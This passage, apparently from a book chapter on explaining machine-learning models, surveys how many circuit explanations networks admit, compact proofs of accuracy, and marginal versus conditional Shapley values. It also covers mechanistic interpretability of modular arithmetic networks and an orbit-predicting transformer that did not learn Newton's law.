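Sutter and colleagues needed elaborate maps to get their result, but very simple maps can also cause problems. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They chose a network this small so they could search its possible explanations systematically.

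They first looked for circuits, here meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly without the rest, and found 85. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to read its units as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with the units' activity. They found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also tried the reverse, starting from an algorithm and looking for places in the network where it fits. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 fits with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

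Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one fit, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. In a bigger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits.

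Some of this variety is harmless. Two circuits count as different if one has a single extra connection, so many of the 85 may be near-copies. A network may also really do the same job in two ways at once. Suppose that the bank flags joint applications that only one partner has signed, and that a and b are 1 if the respective partner has signed. Both of these formulas give 1 for exactly one signature and 0 otherwise:

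ReLU(a + b) − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1)

ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

The upper formula counts the signatures and cancels the count if there are two. The lower one checks, for each partner, whether only that partner has signed. If a network adds the two results and flags anything above 0.5, an engineer can delete either half and the other will still flag the right applications. Each half is a perfect circuit, but neither explains the whole network, which uses both. The circuit test doesn't detect this because it doesn't measure what the deleted parts were doing. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria that would require researchers to justify leaving a part out.

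Stricter criteria may still leave more than one explanation. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), the map between a given detailed model and a given coarse one is not unique. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that agreement between two models under matching interventions does not establish where in the detailed model each coarse variable is located.

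If the bank only wants to predict or control its network, it can use any explanation that works. Méloux and colleagues compare this with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. The refused applicant has more cause to object, because she asked for the actual reason. With thousands of explanations that pass the same tests, the bank could pick the one that makes it look best.

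### Shorter proofs

One way to choose between explanations is to prefer short ones that cover a lot. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) states the general principle that good explanations compress observations by exploiting regularities in them. By this principle, the weight file explains so little because it is as long as the network. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) makes a similar criticism of an earlier study of networks that do clock arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 is 2. The earlier study described part of a network by trying every input, so the description was the same as what it described and compressed nothing.

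In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found a way to measure this. They trained 151 small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They then proved lower limits on each network's accuracy over all 64⁴ (nearly 17 million) possible lists. Running a network on every list gives its exact accuracy without any knowledge of how it works. A shorter proof has to skip cases, and justifying that requires knowing something about the network's mechanism.

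An attention step gives each number in the list a share of influence, and the network copies the numbers in proportion to these shares. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its influence by about 3.4, so a 40 has nearly 70,000 times as much influence as a 31 in the same list. One proof uses little more than the fact that the network blends numbers in this way. To cover the list 7, 12, 40, 31, it only has to check lists that contain 40, 31 and at most one of the other two numbers. Shorter proofs also use the fact that a number's influence depends almost entirely on its size, and treat all the much smaller numbers together.

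Gross and colleagues tried 102 kinds of proof on every network. Three of them show the pattern, with the guarantees averaged over the 151 networks:

| Proof | Estimated operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Checks every list | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Uses the blending of numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.31% |
| Uses most of the mechanism | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |

The networks are the same in every row. The guarantee falls because a proof must cover the worst case for anything it leaves unexplained. Small leftover numbers in different parts of a network could all shift the output in the same wrong direction, and the proof must allow for this unless someone can rule it out. In some of the short proofs, this reduced the guarantee to about three in a million. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be higher when the simple account of attention fitted the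 network more closely, so the guarantee also gives some indication of how faithful an explanation is.

Gross and colleagues admit that the proofs did not lead to any new kind of insight. They had already worked out the mechanism by ordinary methods, so the experiment is better evidence that understanding shortens proofs than that short proofs provide understanding.

Later work used the method to compare rival explanations. Two teams had studied networks that combine permutations (for example, finding the single shuffle of five cards that has the same effect as two shuffles in a row) and had disagreed about how the networks do it. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, could not get a useful guarantee from either explanation. Their own explanation, which combines the two, gave a proof that ran three times as fast as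 checking every case and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. For the rest, a weak guarantee could mean that the explanation is wrong or only that the proof is loose.

Until recently, people had to write such proofs by hand for each kind of network. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes how to generate them from a crosscoder, a tool that rewrites the activity of many layers as a single list of features. The main test case was a 33-million-weight language model that writes simple stories. The guarantees are informative for single layers of a certain type, but the errors are still too large to give an informative guarantee for the whole model.

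Compression also gives some protection against maps that fit everything. Explaining a network by an algorithm requires both the algorithm and the map, and if the map is itself a neural network with several layers, the two together are no longer short. But there is no agreed way to weigh brevity against accuracy. People have to decide whether a guarantee of 95% in 34 million operations is better than one of 70% in 2 million, because the mathematics doesn't settle it.

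### What a proof about the network leaves open

When a network picks the largest of four numbers, arithmetic determines the right answers, so a proof of its accuracy covers every possible case. Arithmetic does not determine who repays a loan, so although the bank could prove that its network was right about 95% of past customers by running it on them, this would prove nothing about its accuracy on next year's customers. The bank could also prove some facts about every possible applicant's score, such as that equal rises in both incomes leave it unchanged, but these facts would not show whether the applicant would repay.

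Causal abstraction is transitive, so if the network h were a causal abstraction of the phenomenon f, every causal abstraction of h would also be one of f. The bank could then learn what causes defaults from a good explanation of its network. Oh and Jin denied that reliability and faithfulness justify this inference. To justify it, the bank would have to show that interventions on borrowers match interventions on the network. They don't match for the refused applicant's changes of address, because removing those changes alters the network's output but not her risk of default. No theorem about h alone can reveal this mismatch, because it also depends on f.

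The same would be true of a network that predicts heart disease from total cholesterol. Its owners might be able to prove in a few lines how it uses that number, but doctors would still have to try both diets on patients to learn that total cholesterol is the wrong thing to change.

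## Controlled comparisons: one model, two questions, two answers

Researchers can test whether the choice of question matters by asking different questions about the same trained model and the same case. The credit-sharing method behind SHAP suits this test well because it has two versions that differ in a single step. The bank could use this method to tell the refused applicant how many points of her score came from her changes of address and how many from her debts.

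### Sharing out a prediction

Suppose a singer earns 100 euros a night alone and a pianist earns 60, but together they earn 200. If the singer arrives first, she brings in 100 and the pianist adds another 100. If the pianist arrives first, he brings in 60 and the singer adds 140. The *Shapley value* is a player's average contribution over all orders of arrival, which is 120 for the singer and 80 for the pianist. For M players, the value of player i is

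φᵢ = (1/M!) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all M! orders, S is the group that arrives before i, and v is what a group earns. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never adds anything gets nothing, and shares from separate games can be added together. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) sets out these conditions.

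We explain a network h by treating its inputs as the players. The value v(S) is the output we would expect if we knew only the inputs in S. The shares add up to the difference between this applicant's output and the average output.

But a network cannot run on half an application form, so we have to fill in the unknown inputs. One way is to copy them from other applicants chosen at random, whatever the known inputs are. This breaks any correlation between the known and unknown inputs. The other way is to copy them only from applicants who match on the known inputs, which keeps the correlation. In symbols, the two choices are

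v(S) = E[h(x_S, X_rest)]

v(S) = E[h(X) | X_S = x_S]

where E is an average, x_S stands for the known values, and capital letters stand for values that vary across applicants. Researchers call the upper version marginal or interventional, and the lower one conditional or observational. Shapley's proof doesn't help to choose between them, because it applies only once v is fixed. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, conclude that the many possible choices of v make the uniqueness result meaningless for explaining models.

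Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, use a small example:

h(x) = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃

Each input has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The inputs x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.8, and x₁ is independent of both. We want to explain the output of 6 for the input (1, 1, 1). Suppose we know only that x₂ is 1. Our best guess for x₃ is then 0 if we break the correlation and 0.8 if we keep it, so the expected output is 2 in the first case and 2 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.4 in the second.

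| Known inputs | Expected output, correlation broken | Expected output, correlation kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ | 2 | 4.4 |
| x₃ | 3 | 4.6 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 5 | 5 |

Learning x₁ always adds 1, so its share is 1 in both versions. With the correlation broken, x₂ adds 2 and x₃ adds 3 in every order, so the shares equal the weights. With the correlation kept, x₂ adds 4.4 if it comes before x₃ but 5 − 4.6 = 0.4 if it comes after, so its share is the average, 2.4. The same calculation gives x₃ a share of 2.6. The two versions therefore give x₂ and x₃ different shares, although the model and the case are the same. If x₂ and x₃ were perfectly correlated, they would get 2.5 each, however their combined weight of 5 was split between them.

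### Three experiments from 2020

When Chen and colleagues wrote, researchers were arguing about whether the marginal or the conditional version of Shapley values was right. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) had argued that Shapley values generally fail as explanations. Chen and colleagues replied that each version works if it matches the question, since the marginal version is "true to the model" and the conditional version is "true to the data".

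To show the difference, they trained a linear model to predict death within five years, using records of 25,535 participants in an American health survey. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index, so the marginal version gave body mass index no credit. The conditional version gave it some credit, and gave the other inputs less, because body mass index is correlated with inputs the model does use. Both results are correct, since the model never computes anything from body mass index, but knowing a participant's body mass index would help someone guess the model's output.

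In this model, a wider waist and higher blood pressure lowered the predicted risk of death, but this does not show that either one protects people.

For a question about the model, Chen and colleagues simulated loan applicants. They trained a logistic regression on data from the lending site LendingClub to predict default, then ranked each applicant's details by their Shapley values. They replaced up to ten details, in ranked order, with the average applicant's and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. The risk fell much further when the ranking used marginal Shapley values.

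This result follows from the definition of the marginal version. In a linear model, an input's marginal share is its weight times its distance from the average, βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), which is exactly how far the output falls when somebody sets that input to its average. In the example above, changing x₃ from 1 to 0 lowers the output by 3, its marginal share, not by 2.6. The same holds for the logistic regression, because Chen and colleagues measured the logarithm of the odds, in which that model is linear. The simulation therefore illustrates what the marginal version means, but it isn't independent evidence that this version helps applicants. It also measured only predicted defaults, and the experiments on advice to applicants showed that a change can improve the model's prediction without improving a person's real prospects.

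For a question about the world, they used real measurements of gene activity from patients with leukaemia. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated each patient's response to a drug by adding up the activity of those genes, plus some noise. They then trained a Lasso, a linear model that gives most inputs a weight of zero, and ranked the genes by their average conditional Shapley values and by their average marginal ones. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes than the marginal one at every point in the list, and both did better than chance.

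This happens because a Lasso tends to select one gene from a correlated group and leave out the others. If it selects a neighbour of the gene that matters, the marginal version gives the right gene no credit. The conditional version spreads credit over the group, so the right gene gets some, but so do neighbours that have no effect on the response. That is useful for choosing genes to test in a laboratory, but much less useful for identifying which genes matter.

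Chen and colleagues found that they could instead spread the credit during training, by replacing the Lasso with an Elastic Net, which shares weight among correlated inputs. The marginal version recovered more of the right genes with the Elastic Net than with the Lasso. Training the new model took seconds, whereas the preparatory calculations for the conditional version had taken six hours. So an explanation that is true to the model can also be informative about the data, if the developers choose a suitable model.

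### From linear models to networks

All these models were linear, but both versions are defined for any function, so the same choice arises with a deep network. The simple formula for marginal shares no longer applies, though. The conditional version also becomes harder to compute, because researchers have to estimate how every group of inputs depends on every other.

A more serious problem is that breaking correlations creates impossible inputs, such as a 19-year-old applicant who has spent thirty years in the same job. A linear model applies the same weights to this applicant as to everyone else, but a deep network wasn't trained on such people, so its output for them could be almost anything. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, give the example of a network that recognises handwritten digits. Computing marginal shares for its pixels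 requires combining parts of different digits into images that don't look like any digit. They regard this as the clearest reason to avoid the marginal version.

They also point out that many different functions can agree on all realistic inputs. Suppose that the bank's form asks twice whether the applicant owns her home. The answers x₁ and x₂ are 1 for yes and 0 for no, they always match, and half of all applicants are owners. One network outputs x₁, and another outputs 101x₁ − 100x₂. Both give 1 for every owner and 0 for everybody else. These are the shares for an owner:

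| Network | Correlation broken | Correlation kept |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| 101x₁ − 100x₂ | 50.5 and −50 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

The marginal shares of 50.5 and −50 look absurd as an explanation of an ordinary decision because they come from impossible applicants, who both own and don't own their homes.

However, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) give a good reply in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the computer. No applicant can both own her home and not own it, but a clerk can easily enter that combination by mistyping one of the answers, and the network will still produce an output. From the shares of 50.5 and −50, the bank can correctly conclude that a single typing error would change the score by 100 points or more, which it couldn't learn from the conditional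 shares.

Janzing and colleagues argue against the conditional version using the network that outputs x₁. The conditional version gives x₂ a share of 0.25, although the network ignores x₂. They add that SHAP's creators had proposed the conditional version in theory and used the marginal one only as an easier approximation. They think the marginal version was the right choice and that attempts to improve on it were a mistake.

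Their reply works if the question is how the trained network responds to its inputs, but less well if the question is how it treats actual applicants, because marginal shares may then depend heavily on cases that never arise.

Frye and colleagues studied a neural network that predicted from American census data whether people earned more than 50,000 dollars. They trained it further with a penalty for responding to a person's sex. The new version had the same accuracy as the original and made the same prediction for over 98.5% of people. The marginal importance of sex fell to zero, while the conditional importance stayed about the same.

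They conclude that the marginal version can hide discrimination. But Janzing and colleagues consider it an error to give credit to an input that the network doesn't use. The two teams are asking different questions. The marginal answer is right for an auditor who wants to know whether the network calculates with the entry for sex, while the conditional answer is right for one who wants to know whether a person's sex carries information about the network's decisions, perhaps through their occupation. The dispute over race and COMPAS depended on the same ambiguity.

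Another of their tests is less convincing because it assumes an answer to the question in dispute. They generated records with 20 measurements each, made the first five measurements inconsistent with the rest in 1% of the records, and trained a forest of decision trees to find these outliers. The forest found all of them. They counted an explanation as wrong unless those five measurements had the largest shares. The marginal version was wrong in a quarter of cases when there was very little noise and in two thirds when there was more, while the conditional version did far better. But the five measurements explain why the record is unusual, and the forest may have detected this in some other way. The test shows that the conditional version explains the data better, but not that it explains the forest better.

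### Jack's diagnosis

In an example from the philosopher David Watson, a highly accurate program diagnoses a patient, Jack, with a rare disease. Jack has no symptoms and the treatment is dangerous, so he and his doctor ask why. The company that licenses the program replies that they should accept the diagnosis because the program is accurate.

Their question, like the refused applicant's, could be about the program or about the world, in this case Jack's body. Watson treats these as two levels at which one can explain the diagnosis. He argues that everybody wants a faithful explanation, but people often don't specify which level it should be faithful to. He calls this problem *ambiguous fidelity*.

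Causal questions are usually hard because the future may not resemble the past, because a hidden factor may produce both the supposed cause and its effect, and because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. Watson points out that none of these difficulties affects a static, deterministic and accessible program. If nobody retrains it, it will behave tomorrow as it does today. If it uses no random numbers, the same data will always give the same diagnosis. If Jack's doctor can run it at will, she can lower the heart rate in his record, leave everything else alone, and compare the two results.

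Suppose the diagnosis then disappears. The doctor knows for certain that the recorded heart rate affected the program's output, but she has no reason to think that slowing Jack's heart with a drug would cure him. His heart rate may only be a sign of some unmeasured process that causes the disease. A drug would also change things she held fixed in the record, such as his blood pressure. The edited record may even describe a patient who could not exist.

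The three conditions often fail in practice. A company may retrain its program every week, or refuse to let outsiders run it. Even with full access, there may be too many combinations to try. An exact Shapley calculation for 20 inputs involves over a million (2²⁰) groups. These obstacles are practical, but the obstacles to finding out why Jack is ill remain even if his doctor can run the program as often as she likes.

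Watson concludes that the two sides in the dispute over Shapley values were never really disagreeing. He recommends the marginal version for checking a model, for example if Jack suspects that the program misdiagnosed him because of his race. He recommends conditional measures, combined with a causal model of the system, for learning about the disease. The first recommendation is sound. The second depends heavily on the causal model, because conditional measures alone can be badly wrong about causes.

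### True to the data, wrong about the cause

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show this with a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. In their example, the patient's glucose reading is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise

where C is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast and Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 if not. Suppose the reading is 130. After a small breakfast with C = 20, we would expect about 93 from a healthy patient and 133 from a diabetic one, so the patient probably has diabetes. After a large breakfast with C = 110, we would expect about 129 and 169, so the patient is probably healthy. For the same reading, a larger breakfast therefore makes diabetes less likely, and conditional Shapley values present carbohydrates as protective. But the breakfast had no influence on whether the patient has diabetes.

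Carbohydrates would get negative shares in the marginal version too, because a network that predicts diabetes well from both numbers has to lower its estimate when the breakfast was large. Those shares would describe the network correctly, and the only mistake would be to take them as a fact about diabetes.

Martin and Haufe's own method treats the other inputs as if someone had set them by intervention, and it then gives carbohydrates no credit. This calculation requires knowing that breakfast and diabetes both affect the glucose reading but don't affect each other. Martin and Haufe argue that observations alone cannot generally provide such knowledge.

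Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, develop a related approach. They consider a model that predicts salary from age, education and seniority. The marginal version ignores the fact that education can lead to seniority. The conditional version takes this into account, but it also adjusts the person's likely age when it takes their education as known, although nobody gets older by being given a degree. Their alternative is to define

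v(S) = E[Y | do(S = s)]

which is the salary we would expect if somebody actually gave a person the characteristics in S. The word "interventional" is confusing here. In the marginal version, someone intervenes on the numbers in the computer, whereas in this version someone intervenes on people. The calculation requires a diagram of which characteristics cause which, and the diagram has to come from outside the model.

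An experiment by Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, makes it possible to compare all three kinds of answer. The model is h(x) = 2x₁ + x₃, and x₂ has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁ although the model doesn't use it. To apply this to loans, let x₁ be how often an applicant has moved, x₂ how insecure her work is, and x₃ how much she owes. Gnasso measures how much of the variation in the model's output each input accounts for across all cases:

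| Input | Correlation broken | Correlation kept |
|---|---|---|
| Moves | 4 | 2.72 |
| Insecure work | 0 | 1.28 |
| Debt | 1 | 1 |

If insecure work causes both the moves and the defaults, as in the refused applicant's case, an explanation of defaults should give the moves no credit, but both columns give them some. Keeping the correlation shifts some of the credit to insecure work, but most of it stays with the moves.

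Gnasso repeated the experiment 60 times with 500 cases each. The conditional method detected the importance of x₂ every time, while the marginal method reported any importance for it in only 5% of the runs. But the conditional estimates' 95% confidence intervals overstated their precision, containing the true value only 77% of the time for x₁ and 70% for x₂. Gnasso finds that larger samples don't fix this when inputs are very strongly correlated.

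### The dispute in 2026

Researchers now widely accept that the two versions answer different questions, but they haven't agreed on which should be the default. Gnasso writes that the choice is "not a settled matter". According to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), the most common software packages use the marginal version. Yet *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), published the same month, describes the conditional version as standard. A reader therefore can't tell which question a chart of Shapley values answers unless its makers say so, and Sarpong and Commey want researchers to specify this whenever they publish one.

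How clear users find an explanation is a poor guide to which version to use. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated several versions. The one they found clearest treats every unknown input as independent of all the others, so it breaks even more correlations than the ordinary marginal version and produces more impossible cases. It may be easy to follow because it leaves out how the inputs are related in the world.

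Some researchers who want to explain the world no longer do so by explaining a predictive model. *FADO* (November 2026) describes a network that receives a table of data and directly estimates what would happen if somebody changed each characteristic in reality. Its developers trained it on simulated data, for which they could calculate the right answers. Since a table of observations is usually compatible with several causal explanations, the network's estimates for real data must depend partly on the kinds of process its developers chose to simulate.

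## Networks taken apart: finding the learned model

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* study a network's weights and the activity between its layers to work out how it gets from its inputs to its outputs. Computing Shapley values, by contrast, only requires running the network. If a network contains a learned model of borrowers or planets, mechanistic interpretability is the most direct way to find it. An explanation of the network might then also explain something about borrowers or planets.

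### Are there explanations inside a network?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract. A network that does well on new cases must have learned regularities in its training data, and its internal steps use them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the ideal account of these steps the network's *ur-explanation*. An explanation is *behaviourally faithful* if it gives the same outputs as the network, and *explanatorily faithful* if its intermediate steps also match the network's, layer by layer. For example, a program that calculates n(n + 1)/2 is behaviourally faithful to one that adds 1 + 2 + … + n, but not explanatorily faithful.

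To link these internal steps to the world, Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories were not at least roughly true. They apply it to both arrows in f ← h ← g. A network's success on new cases would be a miracle if nothing inside it corresponded to the things and laws it makes predictions about. It would also be a miracle if a researcher's explanation that correctly predicts the activity in every layer did not roughly match the ur-explanation.

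The argument is stronger for the arrow from g to h, because researchers can check every layer and intervene wherever they like. The argument for the arrow from h to f faces Oh and Jin's objection that a network can predict perfectly and still work quite differently from the phenomenon. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves acknowledge that some networks memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb. So researchers have to check whether each network contains an explanation worth extracting.

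Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, propose studying neural networks as biologists study organisms. Researchers would break a network's behaviour down into simpler functions, find the parts that perform them, and rebuild those parts to check the account. Kästner and Crook think separate tools such as LIME cannot replace this work, just as an EEG measures the brain's electrical activity but does not reveal its structure.

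One example is CLIP, a network that matches images with text. When an apple had a label reading "phone" stuck on it, CLIP classified it as a phone. A heat map could have shown that the label mattered, but not why. Researchers who looked inside the network found units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explains the mistake and predicts similar ones. Researchers studying curve detectors in InceptionV1 followed biological practice by ruling out a rival explanation, that the units were detecting particular curved objects. They tested the units on artificial curves with different colours and fillings, and the units still responded.

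One objection is that biologists still don't understand the brain after decades of such work. Kästner and Crook reply that networks are much easier to study, since researchers know every connection and can carry out any experiment exactly. They admit that the work is slow and expensive, and may not be worth doing when little is at stake.

### Adding on a circle

Researchers have had some of their clearest successes with small networks that do arithmetic. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 from any sum of 113 or more, so 60 + 70 is 17. After training on 30% of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, the network added the other pairs almost perfectly, and the researchers worked out the method it used.

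The network places the numbers on circles. On a circle with frequency k, the number n lies k × n/113 turns from the starting point, and the network stores this position as a cosine and a sine. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles. Writing w for 2πk/113, the network adds a and b in three steps:

1. It looks up cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. It combines them into the position of the sum, using two identities from school trigonometry:

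   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. It gives every possible answer c the score

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

   which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

One circle is not enough, because some wrong answers score almost as well as the right one. At frequency 14, adding 8 to an answer moves it 112/113 of the way round the circle, almost back to the same point. For 60 + 70, the wrong answer 25 therefore scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer, 17. A lower frequency has fewer near misses, but *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that its peaks are less sharp, so it separates neighbouring numbers less well. The network solves this problem by adding the scores from five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42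 and 52. If all five count equally, 17 gets 5 points and 25 gets only 1.4. The highest-scoring wrong answers are then 1 and 33, with about 2.6 each.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account and found that the formula explains 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Of the 512 units in the middle layer, 433 closely follow a pattern with a single frequency, and replacing their activity with the matching formulas left the accuracy unchanged. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the network much worse, while removing everything else reduced its error by 70%. The removals are especially strong evidence because a pattern can be present in a network without affecting its answers.

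The account also explains why the network's performance on new pairs improved suddenly during training. The network had memorised its training examples after about 1,400 passes through them, but it kept failing on new pairs for thousands more. The circles were forming gradually during those later passes, although its performance didn't show it, and the sudden improvement came when the network shed what it had memorised.

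### One task, several methods

A network with a slightly different design may add differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call the method above "the Clock". Some of their networks also place the numbers on circles, but then take the midpoint between two numbers instead of adding their angles.

On a clock face, the midpoint between 10 and 3 lies in the direction halfway between 12 and 1. So does the midpoint between 11 and 2, while the midpoint between 6 and 7 lies in the opposite direction. All three pairs add to 1 on the clock, and all three midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. A network can therefore find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza, so Zhong and colleagues call this method the Pizza.

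The Pizza works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of a circle. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. A network that uses the Pizza should therefore have lower scores for pairs that are nearly opposite. Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in a network whose attention step they had fixed in advance. On each of its three main circles, a formula for the Pizza explained 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and a formula for the Clock explained about 75%. With only one circle left, the network got 33% of the sums right, and with three it got 91%. So the network uses several circles partly to compensate for the pairs that each one handles poorly.

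Small changes to a network's width or attention can switch it from one method to the other. Some networks use both, and others use neither. Networks often add differently from the one that Nanda and colleagues studied, even when they give the same answers.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one method, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. With this theorem, one can identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

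Because 113 is prime, a network cannot use exact remainders here, but it can use something similar. In the sum above, frequency 14 narrowed the answer down to 17 and a few numbers at intervals of about 8, such as 9 and 25. The other frequencies produce different shortlists, and only 17 fits all of them well. McCracken and colleagues proved that units which follow a simple wave pattern must use shortlists of this kind. They then trained networks with one to four layers in a wide range of settings. In most of these settings, they could replace the units' activity with fitted waves without making the network less accurate. The number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of the modulus, as their theory predicted.

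McCracken and colleagues don't know why networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable table of number positions learn every possible frequency, while networks with either an added layer or such a table learn only a few.

Their result doesn't refute Zhong and colleagues. In causal abstraction terms, the shared method is a coarser model that merges the Clock and the Pizza. It is enough to explain why both kinds of network need several frequencies, but not to predict which pairs will cause trouble if an engineer removes some of the circles. This makes it harder to defend Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view that a network has only one ur-explanation. They also accept that researchers always interpret a network at some chosen level of precision, so at best it has one ur-explanation per level. Méloux and colleagues found thousands of explanations for a single small network, which casts doubt even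 on this weaker claim.

### Finding the right vocabulary

Trigonometry was essential to these explanations, but researchers who use the wrong mathematics can miss a pattern. Two earlier teams studied networks that multiply in modular arithmetic and reported that the networks use all frequencies, with no clear pattern. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, found a simple pattern after reordering the numbers.

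Modulo 113, every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3. For example, 9 is 3² and 27 is 3³, and their product is 3⁵, which is 243, or 17 modulo 113. Adding exponents therefore multiplies the numbers, so a network that can add on a circle can also multiply if it first converts numbers into exponents. With the numbers in their usual order, none of the 512 units in the middle layer clearly followed a single frequency. When Nguyen sorted the numbers by exponent, 496 of the units did. Only four frequencies stood out in the network's table of number positions. One of them flips between two values each time the exponent goes up by one, so it distinguishes even exponents, which belong to perfect squares modulo 113, from odd ones.

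About 80% of training runs with different random starting points produced this method. Nanda and colleagues removed frequencies to see whether their network would fail. Nguyen does not report a test like this, so the evidence that the network depends on these four frequencies is less direct.

Some critics worry that networks use concepts that people don't have. Kästner and Crook reply that scientists often invent concepts as needed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it a conjecture that people can understand nearly everything important in a network, and admit that their field depends on it. Nguyen's result is encouraging because what had looked like noise turned out to be familiar mathematics, but mathematicians had worked it out long before anyone trained the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect that researchers will need very little biology to interpret a network that models proteins, and will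 be able to learn biology from it. The arithmetic networks don't support this expectation, because researchers had to know a lot about the subject before they could recognise what the networks had learned, and the bank has no equivalent theory of why people default.

### Good predictions without Newton's law

With arithmetic, a proof is enough to show that a network's method is right. Planets provide a harder test. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be by describing their orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits by a force that depends on two masses and the distance r between them:

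F = G m₁m₂/r²

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that can predict orbits has also learned Newton's mechanics. They simulated ten million sequences of planets moving around a sun and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

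Vafa and colleagues then tested the network without looking inside it, by training copies of it on 100 small new tasks with only a few examples each. A network that already uses masses, velocities and relative positions should easily learn anything that depends on them. But the copies often gave different answers for solar systems in nearly the same state, and similar answers for systems in very different states.

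Next, Vafa and colleagues trained the network to predict forces. It did badly on our solar system after seeing 1% of the true forces. In a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, they ran the network's predictions through a program that searches for the best-fitting formula. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different laws of gravity. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three did not include distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same program recovered Newton's law in every sample.

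The comparison may be a little unfair. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the network probably had little information about it, while the comparison model had the exact value. But this can't explain why most of the laws left out the distance, which follows directly from the positions.

Vafa and colleagues suggest that networks learn only as much about a situation as they need to predict what comes next. As evidence, they trained a network to predict moves in the board game Othello, then trained it further to reconstruct the board. It often put pieces on the wrong squares, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. The same may be true of the orbit network, since one can predict where a planet will be without knowing the force on it.

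The experiment shows only what the network can readily use, so somebody might still find a planet's distance from the sun in its activity. Even so, the result weakens the argument that a network's success would be a miracle unless it had captured something real. This network did extremely well on solar systems it had never seen, but it had apparently not learned the law that governs them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could answer that it must have captured something real, such as the shape of the orbits. That seems right, but then the argument shows only that a successful network has learned some regularity, and a researcher who hopes to discover a law of nature needs to know which one.

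### A readable substitute

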